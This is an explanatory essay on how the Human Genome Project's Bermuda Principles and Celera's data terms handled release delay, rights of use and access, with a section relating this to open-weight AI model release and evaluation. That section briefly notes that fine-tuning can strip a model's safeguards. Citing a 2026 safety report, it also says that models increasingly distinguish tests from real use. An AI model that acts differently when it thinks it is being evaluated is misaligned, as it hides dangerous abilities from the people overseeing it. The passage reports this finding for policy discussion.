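# Open release rules in a public versus private technology race: the Bermuda Principles and frontier AI

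## The two human genome projects and the basic terms

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was an international effort, funded by governments and charities, to produce a reference sequence of human DNA. It ran from 1990 to 2003. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, its leaders agreed to what are now called the Bermuda Principles: the large publicly funded centres would release new human sequence rapidly, preferably daily, into the public domain. In May 1998 an instrument maker and a prominent geneticist announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the same genome within three years and sell access to the data.

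What happens when a public project and a private one pursue the same thing, and one has promised in advance to give its results away? The question has come up again with AI. Companies that build large AI models decide case by case whether outsiders may download them and how much of their safety testing to publish. A release norm, meaning a shared rule on what a producer must make available, when, to whom and on what terms, would settle some of those decisions beforehand. Whether the genome precedent helps depends a good deal on what each side was making and how easily others could copy, check and use it.

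### Reading and assembling a genome

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, or bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding their order. The human genome has about three billion bases, and no machine of the 1990s could read a chromosome from end to end. Laboratories instead broke the DNA into fragments, made many copies of them, read a few hundred bases from each, and used a computer to work out how the pieces fitted together.

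The computer looks for overlaps between reads. If one read ends with the same run of letters that another begins with, the two probably sit next to each other, and the computer joins them into a longer stretch. Finding enough overlaps requires reading every region several times. Celera's scientists reported 27,271,853 reads totalling 14.8 billion bases in *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), an average of roughly 540 bases per read and about five reads over each position in the genome.

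Repeats are the main difficulty. Some passages of human DNA occur almost identically in several places, so an overlap there can join pieces that belong far apart. The HGP's answer was to map first: its researchers worked out where large pieces of DNA lay on the chromosomes, then sequenced each piece separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and left the ordering to the computer, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. (In the event Celera's assembly also drew on the HGP's public data.)

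Assembled sequence is useful long before it is reliable. Unfinished sequence consists of preliminary assembled stretches that contain gaps and errors, while finished sequence has passed checks against the agreed accuracy standard. The draft of June 2000 covered 90 percent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, while the version of April 2003 covered 92 percent and had fewer than 400, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the genome arm of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Even the most productive centres each finished only 20 to 25 million bases in 1997, according to Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998). At that rate, a single centre would have needed more than a century to finish the human genome. A release rule that covers only finished sequence therefore lets a laboratory withhold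 useful data for a long time.

This work produces a reference genome, a standard copy that researchers compare with the DNA of patients, families or whole populations. When a clinic reports that someone carries a variant, it usually means that the person's DNA differs from the reference. The HGP's reference combines DNA from several people. About 70 percent of the original came from one anonymous donor and the rest from 19 others.

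### Where the data went, and when

GenBank is the NIH's public collection of DNA sequences. Anyone can search it, often to find known sequences that resemble an unfamiliar one. GenBank exchanges new entries every day with partner databases in Europe and Japan, so a deposit in one soon appears in the others. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs GenBank, sets out the terms in *GenBank Overview*. NCBI places no restrictions on using or distributing the data, but warns that some depositors may claim patents or other rights in what they submitted. It will also withhold a new entry until an agreed date if the depositor fears that early release would compromise a publication.

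That last provision means a scientist can deposit a sequence without yet releasing it. The database makes this possible, but somebody else has to decide the release delay, which is the time between producing something and letting outsiders see it.

Before 1996, most biologists released their data when they published. Journal articles brought credit and jobs, and a scientist who released data early risked a rival publishing the analysis first. A recent review, *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences*, describes the old norm as keeping data for as long as possible. Some fields were more open. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the Principles, describes biologists studying the nematode worm who shared unpublished data in the 1970s and 1980s, and protein researchers who already had a database for sharing structures before publication. Human geneticists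 were more guarded. The review therefore goes too far when it repeats a claim that nobody in biomedical research had seriously discussed sharing before the HGP.

The two US agencies behind the HGP, the NIH and the Department of Energy, had also moved the deadline once before. On 7 December 1992, their joint subcommittee approved guidelines saying that researchers should make data and materials public within six months of generating them. The subcommittee called six months "a reasonable maximum in almost all cases" and encouraged researchers to share sooner. The full text appears in *NIH, DOE Guidelines Encourage Sharing of Data, Resources* (Human Genome News, 1993).

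The six-month limit in the 1992 guidelines was looser than daily release but stricter than the journal norm. It ran from when the data were generated, while the journal norm applied only from publication, which might come years later or never. Under the guidelines, a researcher who never wrote the paper still had to release the data. The subcommittee explained that it allowed six months because investigators needed time to verify their results and to "gain some scientific advantage" from their effort, and because some discoveries might need patent protection before anyone would develop them.

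The guidelines had some force behind them too. Applicants who expected to produce significant amounts of data or materials had to explain how and when they would share them. Reviewers judged the plan, the plan became a condition of the grant, and the agencies reviewed compliance before continuing the money. The obvious limit was reach, since the two agencies could impose such terms only on people who wanted their grants. (Some official accounts date this policy to 1991. The Department of Energy had a draft in September of that year, but the approval came in December 1992.)

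### The public project and the company

Researchers at 20 universities and research centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China did the HGP's sequencing. But Maxson Jones and colleagues report that just two funders, the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90 percent of the human sequencing.

Perkin-Elmer and TIGR introduced the company that became Celera in a joint press release, *TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company* (1998). Perkin-Elmer made laboratory instruments. J. Craig Venter, formerly of the NIH, ran The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a non-profit laboratory. The partners noted that scientists had sequenced only about three percent of the human genome, and they promised a facility with more sequencing capacity than the rest of the world combined. Perkin-Elmer would own about 80 percent of the new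 company.

The founders of Venter's company planned to release data more slowly and with more restrictions than the HGP, but not to keep it all secret. Their founding press release included a plan to make sequencing data publicly available. According to Human Genome News in July 1998, the company was expected to release data every quarter while seeking intellectual-property protection for 100 to 300 regions of the genome. The business also included selling subscriptions to a database. Popular histories tend to overstate the contrast between the two projects. For example, *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, on the educational site yourgenome, says that Venter planned to give the information only to paying customers.

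The $300 million that Celera's founders planned to spend is not directly comparable to the $3 billion often given as the HGP's cost. The U.S. Department of Energy explains that the $3 billion is projected funding over 13 years for a wide range of work, including mouse and fly genetics, new technology and research on ethics. Human sequencing took only a small fraction of it.

Most of the main dates below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Timeline*.

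| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The HGP formally begins |
| December 1992 | US funders approve the six-month guidelines |
| February 1996 | HGP leaders agree the Bermuda Principles |
| May 1998 | Perkin-Elmer and Venter announce the company that becomes Celera |
| June 2000 | The HGP and Celera jointly announce working drafts |
| February 2001 | The HGP publishes its draft in *Nature*, Celera its own in *Science* |
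| April 2003 | The HGP announces an essentially complete sequence and ends |

The Bermuda agreement came two years before Celera, so the HGP's leaders did not adopt daily release to counter the company, though they did worry in 1996 about patents on genes. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the funders had turned the Principles into formal policy by early 1998, some months before Venter's announcement. After the announcement, defenders of the HGP pointed to the Principles to set their project apart from Celera's, which is probably why people came to conflate the two events. Even NHGRI's web history, on a page headed *1992*, places the Bermuda statement in 1997, the year of a second meeting there.

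### Prior art

An invention must be new to be patented. Anything already public when someone applies for a patent is prior art, and it can be used to show that the invention is not new.

Suppose a public laboratory deposits a stretch of DNA sequence in GenBank in March and releases it the same day. The stretch contains a gene that nobody has noticed. In June a company sequences the same stretch, its software flags a likely gene, and the company applies for a patent on the sequence. The examiner can cite the March entry and refuse the patent. If the laboratory had waited the full six months that the 1992 guidelines allowed, the examiner might have found no entry to cite in June. Early release can therefore block a patent that later release would come too late to block, even if the public ends up with the same data.

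Such prior art has limits, because a bare sequence does not show what the gene does. A company that discovers the gene's function and a medical use for it may still have something new to patent. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the Bermuda Principles effectively prevented patents on genes of unknown function but hardly endangered patents on genes with a known role and clear commercial value, such as the insulin gene. Preventing gene patents mattered more in the 1990s than it would now, because the US Supreme Court did not rule until June 2013 that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented.

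### Model weights, open-weight models and evaluations

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release them, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. They are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, for example to teach it a rare language or to remove the safeguards its developer built in. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off access. The choice between releasing the weights and keeping them matters most for a frontier model, which is one at or near the highest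 general capability at a given time.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about use. People often call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and the training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Outsiders can therefore run and change the model but can't rebuild it. A developer can open a closed model later, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Not everyone who downloads a model can make equal use of it, since the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune. Open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

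An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. One common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers can use to compare models. Evaluation methods are less established than DNA sequencing. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. A developer could publish an evaluation's results, its method or the test questions themselves. Publishing the questions creates a problem that the genome centres never faced, because a DNA sequence stays accurate however many people read it. Once benchmark questions enter the data that developers use for training, a model can score well because it has seen the answers, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers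 call this data contamination.

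## What the Bermuda Principles required and why

The idea of releasing DNA sequence every day came from scientists who studied the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In the 1960s the biologist Sydney Brenner chose the worm, which is small and easy to keep in a laboratory, for a long research programme in Cambridge, England. Many of the scientists who visited him later set up their own worm laboratories. Their projects took years and produced few early papers, so they kept up with one another through workshops and a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Maxson Jones and colleagues, who interviewed many of the people involved and read the transcripts of the Bermuda meetings, trace the rule directly to these habits.

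### From worm maps to daily sequence

In 1983 John Sulston, a member of the Cambridge laboratory, began a physical map of the worm genome, which would show where cloned pieces of DNA lay along the chromosomes. One or two laboratories could do most of the mapping, but matching the map to known genes required the knowledge of worm biologists in many countries. Sulston therefore sent the map out long before it was complete, so that other laboratories could place their own genes on it and help catch errors. Sharing it early also made them less likely to repeat each other's work. The computer network of the day could not carry large files, so Sulston sent updates on magnetic tape and often waited a month or more before sending one. From the mid-1980s he shared the mapping with Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis.

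The two central laboratories also agreed to limit their own use of the data. One speaker explained in Bermuda in 1996 that they could use it but would "strictly refrain from using it before anybody else does". (The historians quote the transcripts without naming speakers.) A laboratory that produces data for everyone else can easily become their strongest competitor, a problem the worm researchers had addressed before human sequencing began.

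James Watson, who then ran the NIH's genome programme, saw the nearly finished map taped to a wall at a worm meeting in 1989. He decided that the human project should copy the worm researchers' methods, including their way of sharing data.

Sequence was harder to share than maps because early assemblies contained so many errors. In 1992 Sulston and Waterston promised to send sequence to the public databases as soon as they had completed it, without waiting for a paper. But through 1993 they withheld their unfinished sequence because they did not want colleagues to build on it. They changed their minds because the software improved. A program called phred estimated how reliable each base was, and another called phrap assembled the reads. By February 1994 the two laboratories were offering preliminary sequence to other worm biologists on request.

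Sulston and Waterston moved toward daily release over the following year. After a workshop on human chromosome 22 in late 1994, Sulston told Waterston that they needed "an absolute rule" of immediate release, for both human and worm DNA, if they wanted the community's trust. The public databases did not yet take unfinished sequence, so the two laboratories posted it on their own sites. In January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis was posting its data nightly, but the Sanger Centre, the laboratory near Cambridge that Sulston now directed, was posting only weekly.

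### The meeting of February 1996

The Wellcome Trust sponsored the meeting, which ran from 25 to 28 February 1996 at the Hamilton Princess Hotel. About 50 scientists came from countries funding large-scale human sequencing, according to Human Genome News' *International Large-Scale Sequencing Meeting* (1996). The organisers picked Bermuda partly because it was neither the United States nor Britain. About 99 percent of the human genome still needed sequencing, and most of the talk was about who had which maps, who would sequence which region, and how to compare cost and accuracy between centres.

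Sulston and Waterston made their proposal between the second and third sessions, during what Francis Collins, Watson's successor at the NIH, called an "Interlude" in his notes. Collins recorded the proposal as "Timing of Data Release—Immediate (1 kb contigs)". A contig is a continuous stretch of sequence assembled from overlapping reads, and a kilobase (kb) is a thousand bases. Sulston and Waterston chose one kilobase because they thought shorter contigs were unlikely to be accurate. They had put the same threshold in a grant proposal the year before.

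Most people in the room released data more slowly. Eric Lander's group at the Whitehead Institute shared its mapping data about once a month, and researchers sequencing the plant *Arabidopsis* had recently allowed themselves three months. One participant asked why a centre shouldn't finish a piece before releasing it if that took only another week. Another told Sulston and Waterston that many people disliked the idea of "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everybody would see whatever had gone wrong in the past two weeks. This speaker wanted the group to commit to regular release and leave nightly release for later.

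In the last session Waterston led the discussion and edited the wording while Sulston wrote it on a whiteboard. The terms were "automatic release" of assemblies over 1 kb, "preferably daily", and immediate submission of finished sequence, annotated with notes that mark known genes and other features. The text also included an appeal to the funding agencies to foster these policies. Someone then asked for a show of hands.

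### What the text required

The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of genome scientists, published the best-known version after the participants had revised it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* reproduces it in full. Together with the whiteboard text, it set three requirements:

| What | When | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished assemblies longer than 1 kb | As soon as possible; automatically each day at some centres | The centre's own website |
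| Finished, annotated sequence | Immediately | The public databases |
| Plans to sequence a region | In advance | HUGO's website |

The rule covered human genomic sequence from large-scale centres "funded for the public good". It did not cover small laboratories, companies or work on other species.

The text is less strict about daily release than its reputation suggests. Sulston's "preferably daily" became a statement that "in some centres" assemblies would be released every day, which describes those centres' plans without requiring the others to do the same. Mark Guyer, who administered genome grants at the NIH, summed up the agreement shortly afterwards as "perhaps as frequently as daily but maybe weekly would do". Two years later, he gave a stricter account in *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, writing that the meetings had suggested releasing assemblies of 1 to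 2 kb within 24 hours of generating them.

Retellings have made the rule sound even stricter. According to yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, sequences had to enter the public domain "within 24 hours of completion". That wording drops the qualification about some centres, and "completion" obscures that the rule covered unfinished sequence, which was the controversial part. *Genomic data sharing*, a recent comment in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, reprints the original wording in a supplement.

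### Revisions from 1997 to 2000

At a second meeting in 1997, participants raised the threshold for daily release from 1 kb to 2 kb. They also agreed on what "finished" meant, which the first meeting had left somewhat open. Most finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The long-term goal was to have no gaps, and the centre that sequenced a region was responsible for closing them. To check accuracy, centres would swap raw data, reassemble it and compare the result with the sequence in the database.

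The 1997 meeting also limited how much of the genome a centre could reserve. Declaring a region in advance helps others avoid duplicating the work, but it also lets a centre keep rivals out of regions it lacks the capacity to sequence. The participants therefore agreed that a claim would last at most a year and cover at least one million bases. A centre's claims could total up to about three times what it had released in the preceding year.

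The official report of the third meeting, in 1998, shows why they wanted a cap and why the larger centres disliked it. The National Human Genome Research Institute (2012) released the report in response to a freedom-of-information request. The centres had predicted finishing 156 million bases in the year to February 1998 but finished 75 million. Stanford University had predicted 5 million and finished 0.35 million. Counting finished sequence alone, the cap would have let Stanford claim about one million bases for the following year, just enough for the smallest permitted claim. The Sanger Centre, which had finished 21.4 million, could have claimed about 64 million. But it wanted to take responsibility for all of chromosome 1, roughly 250 million bases, because it mapped whole chromosomes at a time and mapping had to start well before sequencing.

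Several participants complained that the cap was too tight when every centre was expanding. The group agreed to treat entries in the index as expressions of interest, without exclusive rights, and to list mapping plans separately from sequencing plans. These changes loosened the cap a good deal. Some participants worried that larger claims would reduce the pressure on centres to produce continuous sequence, and the group left the review of whether centres had done what they promised to future meetings.

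By then GenBank had opened a division for unfinished sequence. In 1998 centres could still post assemblies over 2 kb on the web within 24 hours, but the participants preferred them to use GenBank, so that users could find everything in one place. The participants also agreed to apply the release rule to the mouse. Later that year the HGP extended it to all its model organisms, species biologists study as stand-ins for others, so the rule formally returned to the worm.

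In 2000, the NIH's genome institute extended the release rule again, to cover data from whole-genome shotgun sequencing. The original rule required release once an assembly reached a certain length, which suited centres that worked through mapped pieces and could post each assembly as it grew. It fits the shotgun method badly, because long assembled stretches appear much later. Maxson Jones and colleagues note a similar problem with Celera's promise to release data quarterly, since it is not clear what the company would have released each quarter.

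### Reasons for release, and for daily release

Coordination was the participants' main concern in 1996. The HGP had many centres in several countries, and if two of them sequenced the same stretch, one centre's money was wasted. The advance declarations prevented much of this duplication. Frequent release also showed whether a centre was making progress on the region it had claimed.

The quality argument also came from the worm genome project. If a centre posted its assemblies, other people could find the mistakes, and software could check an assembled sequence against the raw data behind it. Sulston and Waterston told the meeting that academic and commercial groups had made good use of the unfinished sequence that the Sanger Centre posted around *BRCA2*, a gene linked to inherited breast cancer.

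HUGO's text gives fairness as a reason for covering all the large publicly funded centres, which might otherwise gain "a privileged position in the exploitation and control of human sequence information". A centre that withheld its data for three months could spend that time looking for interesting genes before anyone else could. Daily release cut this head start to about a day, and a small laboratory with an internet connection could read the same sequence as the centre that produced it. Tom Maniatis, a biologist at Harvard, checked the new data every night for genes active in neurons.

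Michael Morgan, who organised the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, based the case for open release on funding. He recalled that a few groups were "receiving enormous sums of money to do this job" and were doing it as a public service. Lander largely agreed, though he called the argument realpolitik. One participant, however, warned in 1996 that at least one candidate for high office in the United States would read the statement and conclude that the public project should stop.

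The last argument was that early release would turn sequences of unknown function into prior art and so prevent patents on them. Collins's notes include a principle to that effect, but HUGO's published version of the agreement omits it. The participants had debated at length whether they or HUGO should issue a statement on patents, and HUGO issued one separately in 1997.

Some of these arguments support daily release more strongly than others. Weekly or even monthly posting would probably have been enough to coordinate the work and catch errors, and other genome projects managed with longer delays. Fairness and patents are stronger reasons for the shortest possible delay, because every extra day extends the producer's head start and gives someone more time to file a patent application first. The practice began as a way to run a mapping project, but the case for doing it daily rested heavily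 on competition, which had mattered much less to worm researchers. This fits with the conclusion of Maxson Jones and colleagues that sharing before publication was the important achievement and that the HGP did not strictly need to do it every day.

### The dispute over unfinished data

Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, boycotted the 1996 meeting. He had helped pioneer mapping the yeast genome, and he usually shared his maps with collaborators before publication, but never daily. In May 1996 he wrote to Waterston that no scientist should be "forced into what amounts to real-time release of raw data". He later explained that supervisors needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly or a technician knew what they were doing. He also thought the organisers had turned a technical question into a moral one. Olson favoured open data and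 had no plans to patent sequences, so his objection is hard to attribute to self-interest.

Craig Venter and Mark Adams, then both at TIGR, published their objections in *Science* the same year. They accepted that centres could choose nightly release, but objected to imposing it on every laboratory when the data had been "neither peer-reviewed nor extensively self-reviewed". Venter later called the practice data dumping and complained that it separated producing data from analysing it. Two years after publishing their objections, both were at Celera, which had obvious reasons to prefer slower release, but the company did not exist when they first made the argument.

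The defenders replied that nobody was presenting unfinished data as a final result. Sulston and his colleague David Bentley described daily release as "a prerelease", which anyone was free to use or ignore. Finished sequence would still follow, checked as carefully as before. The Sanger Centre warned users on its site that the preliminary data was incomplete, might contain errors or even misidentified sequence, and was to be used at their own risk. After the meeting, Sulston wrote to Waterston, apparently exasperated that the message had not got through: "Heaven knows I thought I said it enough times."

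The defenders were probably right about the quality of the final product. By 1998 the US centres had twice exchanged raw data and reassembled each other's work. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, most of the clones reviewed in the second round met the accuracy standard, and centres whose sequence fell short reanalysed it. But these exercises tested finished sequence, so they could not show how often people wasted time on errors in preliminary assemblies.

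A warning label also works only if people keep finished and unfinished data apart, and the centres did not always do so. In 1997 the Whitehead Institute reported 2.1 million bases of finished human sequence, but later revised the figure to 0.08 million because the rest was still in progress. The Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute cut its own total from 4 million to 0.96 million for much the same reason. These mistakes were in progress reports, not database entries, but they suggest that it was easy to use "finished" too loosely. The 1997 meeting had already asked for separate databases, and for a note on each unfinished sequence showing how close it was to completion.

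The reply was weakest on the burden for smaller laboratories. A label protects users but doesn't help a centre that has to check its machines, maintain a website and expose its failures every night. HUGO's wording allowed for such centres by limiting daily release to "some" centres, and on that reading Venter and Adams had little to object to. But by 1998 the NIH was requiring its grantees to comply, and 24 hours had become the accepted standard for posting assemblies, so their worry about a uniform rule turned out to be reasonable.

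The two sides agreed more than the exchange in *Science* suggests. Sulston and Waterston had withheld unfinished sequence until 1994, for reasons Olson would have recognised. They began releasing it when the software improved and they thought their assemblies were good enough to show to strangers. Olson did not think everyone's were. Olson and Collins both warmly supported the 99.99 percent standard for finished sequence when the HGP adopted it in 1997, but Venter hated it.

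### Was the agreement unanimous?

HUGO's text begins by stating that all participants endorsed the principles, and Guyer reported that they had "unanimously agreed". Collins was less certain in his notes. He wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one place, but "I think we agreed" in another, about the earlier discussion.

Memories of the meeting also differ. LaDeana Hillier, a bioinformatics specialist from Waterston's laboratory, recalled people sitting in a U-shape and being asked one by one whether they would agree, rather like at the United Nations. Morgan remembered dissenting voices. Olson doubted that even a majority supported the Principles, but he wasn't there. It is also uncertain whether Venter voted. He attended the start of the meeting. Several people recall him leaving early, one insists that he stayed to the end, and Venter himself does not remember. He and Adams both attended the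 1997 meeting, but Olson is not on the attendee list in Wellcome Collection's *Second international strategy meeting on human genome sequencing* (1997).

Some delegates knew about the proposal before the meeting. Lander had already discussed the idea with Sulston and Waterston, and Morgan suspected that the pair had won people over in the bar. But Jane Peterson, who oversaw sequencing grants at the NIH, did not know the proposal was coming. Masahira Hattori of the University of Tokyo had the impression that most of the British and American delegates knew the outline in advance. Sulston and Waterston also had unusual influence. Their two laboratories had produced about half of the finished human sequence that the centres reported by February 1997, and one participant told them during the debate that "the two of you are powerful enough that I'm basically won over".

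The show of hands at the meeting could not bind the agencies that paid the scientists. Quite possibly every hand went up, but that would show only that about 50 scientists liked the idea, or at least did not want to oppose it in public. The official report of the meeting records that people voted "on a personal basis" and that some centres might face legal obstacles. The German, French and Japanese delegates could not commit their governments and had to go home and consult. Even Collins was unsure that he had the authority to agree on behalf of the NIH. *Bermuda 2.0* (Reardon, Ankeny and colleagues, 2016) adds that European and Japanese participants worried that release within 24 hours would make it harder for their scientists to patent discoveries.

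Much the same happened in 1998, when the group urged every publicly funded large-scale sequencing project to release data immediately, whatever the organism. According to their statement, the attendees "agreed unanimously" to support this view as individual scientists. But many of them had left before the votes. In a ballot in the same session on where to hold the next meeting, 22 of the 48 people counted abstained or were absent.

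## How release rules differ in delay, rights of use and access

Release rules that people tend to call open differ in how long they delay release, what uses they allow, and who gets access. Under the Bermuda Principles, anyone could read a sequence and use it for any purpose once a centre had posted it. Other rules were often generous in one respect and strict in another. A laboratory can post data the same night but ask others not to publish from it for a year. It can also wait a year and then attach no conditions, or give the data to some people earlier than to others.

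### Knowledge latency and rights latency

*Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons*, by the legal scholar Jorge Contreras (2010), treats a shared body of scientific data as a commons and names the first two differences, delay and rights of use. Knowledge latency is "the rate at which information enters the commons", and rights latency is the rate at which the knowledge in the commons becomes free to use. Both are easier to picture as waiting times. The first is the time until outsiders can see the data, and the second is the further time until they can use it as they like.

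Patents show why rights latency needs its own measure, since it can be very long even when knowledge latency is short. Eisenberg (2000) pointed out in *Genomics in the public domain* that US law let an inventor publish a discovery and still apply for a patent up to a year later. Everybody could then read about the discovery, but the patent holder could stop them from using it for many years.

Contreras meant the distinction to help people design release rules. Someone drafting a rule identifies the groups with a stake in the data and what each wants, then adjusts the two waits until all of them can accept the result. Scientists who produce data may agree to early release if they get a temporary first claim on publishing the analysis. Contreras thought some compromise of this kind was unavoidable, because without one "these commons, or bodies of data, aren't going to be created", according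 to Washington University in St. Louis' *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields*.

A rule can also restrict use without delaying release. The International HapMap Project, which catalogued common genetic variation between people, at first made users accept a "click-wrap" licence on its website before they could see the data. The licence was meant to stop users from taking out patents that would hinder others, according to the project's own history, quoted by KEI (2025), a group that campaigns on access to knowledge.

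Release rules also differ in who may have the data, which the two latencies don't measure. Under controlled access, only approved users who accept conditions can get it. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* reports that the NIH set up a controlled-access database, dbGaP, in 2006 to protect the privacy of research participants. A single figure for the delay would be misleading, because an approved user may wait only a few weeks for data that everyone else will never see.

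### Six arrangements compared

The German and Japanese figures in this table come from Maxson Jones and colleagues. Both countries exempted some or all of their human sequencing from these delays after disputes with the American and British funders.

| Arrangement | Release delay | Rights of use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines, 1992 | Up to 6 months after generation | Producers could seek patents first | Anyone |
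| Bermuda, 1996 | Preferably a day for unfinished sequence; none once finished | Any use | Anyone |
| German programme, to 1998 | Up to 9 months | Companies could negotiate licences before public release | A group of German companies after up to 6 months; everyone 3 months later |
| Japanese programme, finished sequence, 1998 | Up to 6 months: 3 to report, 3 for checks | Public domain | Anyone |
| Celera's plan, 1998 | Quarterly | Company to seek patents on 100 to 300 regions | The public, alongside a paid database |
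| Celera's terms, 2001 | On publication, about 17 months after human sequencing began | Academics could publish and patent; companies could not use the data commercially without paying | Academics free, with a weekly limit; companies by agreement |

Celera's original plan for quarterly release would have been faster than the 1992 guidelines or the German and Japanese programmes required. Judged by delay alone, the company would have looked more open in 1998 than these two members of the HGP. By 2001 it had become slower as well as more restrictive.

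### How Celera's promise changed

Celera did not keep to the quarterly schedule. In April 2000, when Venter testified to a US House committee, The Washington Times (2000) reported that the company would release no data until its genome map was complete. Eisenberg wrote the same year that the timing and details of the commitment were unclear and seemed to have shifted.

The commitment on rights of use was still generous. Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, promised that researchers would get the whole sequence free on Celera's website once it was finished, with "no restrictions on how scientists can use this data". They could publish from it and patent what they discovered. Celera wanted protection only against other database companies that might copy the sequence and sell it. European law offered databases such protection. US copyright does not cover a collection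 of facts merely because compiling it took hard work, so a company that posted its data freely had little to stop a competitor from reselling it.

By then, five large drug companies already had the data through paid subscriptions to Celera's database. Venter told the committee that nobody accuses a newspaper of secrecy because it charges for subscriptions. The comparison is reasonable for access, but Celera also wanted credit for a scientific discovery, which newspapers do not usually seek.

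Eisenberg explained why Celera would promise to give away data it was selling. Other scientists could not assess Celera's claim to have sequenced the genome without seeing the sequence. A free version also need not ruin the business, since subscribers saw the data earlier and got software and notes on the genes, neither of which Celera planned to release publicly.

### The agreement with *Science*

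Journals normally required authors to deposit new DNA sequence in GenBank when their paper appeared. In December 2000 *Science* announced that it would consider Celera's human genome paper without a GenBank deposit. Celera would instead keep the data on its own website and control access to it. Russo reported in *Negotiating the Human Genome* that long negotiations, partly over data access, had delayed publication for both Celera and the public project.

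The two parties released the final terms in February 2001, about a week before the paper came out. According to California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online*, academic researchers could download a limited amount of data each week for free if they registered and agreed not to pass it to competing database companies. They could publish and patent their findings, and license the patents. They could also get the complete sequence on disc if a senior official of their university also signed the request.

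Celera limited downloads to one million bases a week, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. At that rate, downloading a genome of 2.9 billion bases would take about 56 years, so anyone who wanted to study the whole genome had to request the data on disc.

Researchers at companies could look at Celera's data, but first had to sign an agreement not to commercialise their results or redistribute the data, as Smaglik (2000) reported in *Nature*. To use the data commercially, they had to pay Celera. *Science* kept a full copy in escrow in case Celera later tightened the terms.

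For academics, Celera kept most of what Venter had promised in 2000. They had the rights of use he had described, though the weekly limit was new. Celera did not do the same for scientists in industry, unless "no restrictions" had only ever applied to academics. Venter said in February 2001 that he was keeping his word to make the data available. It was available by then, but not on all the terms he had promised.

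### Whether this counted as publication

Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute said that *Science* "seems confused about the purpose of scientific publication". BBC News' *Genome data access row* (2000) reported his argument that discovery slows down when authors can restrict how readers use knowledge. Celera's readers had to ask permission to build on its results, whereas on this view readers should be able to build on any published result without asking.

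The restrictions hindered bioinformatics, the computer analysis of large amounts of biological data, the most. Someone studying a single gene could get the short stretch of sequence they needed from Celera's site in minutes, but comparing thousands of genes requires having all the sequence at once, preferably in the same database as everybody else's. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Smaglik that the deal was "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology".

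In July 2000, David Haussler and Jim Kent put the HGP's draft sequence on the internet and built the first web tool for exploring it, according to *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021). Doing the same with Celera's sequence would have let any rival database company copy it. Academics had to agree not to give such companies Celera's data, so Celera would presumably have objected.

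Harold Varmus, a former director of the NIH who had advised *Science* on the terms, worried that if a company could publish while holding back data, an academic might ask for the same treatment. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had at first welcomed the deal as a way to get more companies to release their data. Within days he told Smaglik that the terms for private scientists looked unworkable and that both sectors should have the data.

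The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, replied that its policy was to ensure that other scientists could check a paper's conclusions, and that Celera's terms allowed this. He also argued that publishing with restrictions was better than not publishing, as Genome Biology (2002) reported. Both arguments have some merit, because an academic who doubted Celera's assembly could get the full sequence and test it, and without an agreement the company might have kept everything for its subscribers.

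Kennedy judged Celera's terms by whether readers could verify the result, while the critics judged them by whether readers could reuse it. The terms were reasonably good for verification, but they were inadequate for reuse by companies or by anyone who wanted to merge Celera's data into a public resource. In *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, took a position closer to the critics'. It said that when a database is itself the result a paper reports, readers should get it on the same basis as if it were printed in the journal. On that basis, access would not usually depend on where a reader works.

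*Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* (Russo) reports that in 2002 Kennedy called the Celera arrangement "an aberration" but would not promise never to repeat it. That April, *Science* published a rice genome from the agricultural company Syngenta, which, like Celera, kept its data on a private database, according to *Publication with a pinch of privatisation* (Moore, 2002). Commercial users could check Syngenta's conclusions and publish their own interpretation, but needed a licence to commercialise anything they found.

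Celera's sequence reached GenBank in 2005, when the company stopped selling subscriptions. In Contreras's terms, the knowledge latency ended in February 2001 for anyone willing to sign Celera's access agreement, and the rights latency lasted about four more years.

### Credit for the people who produce the data

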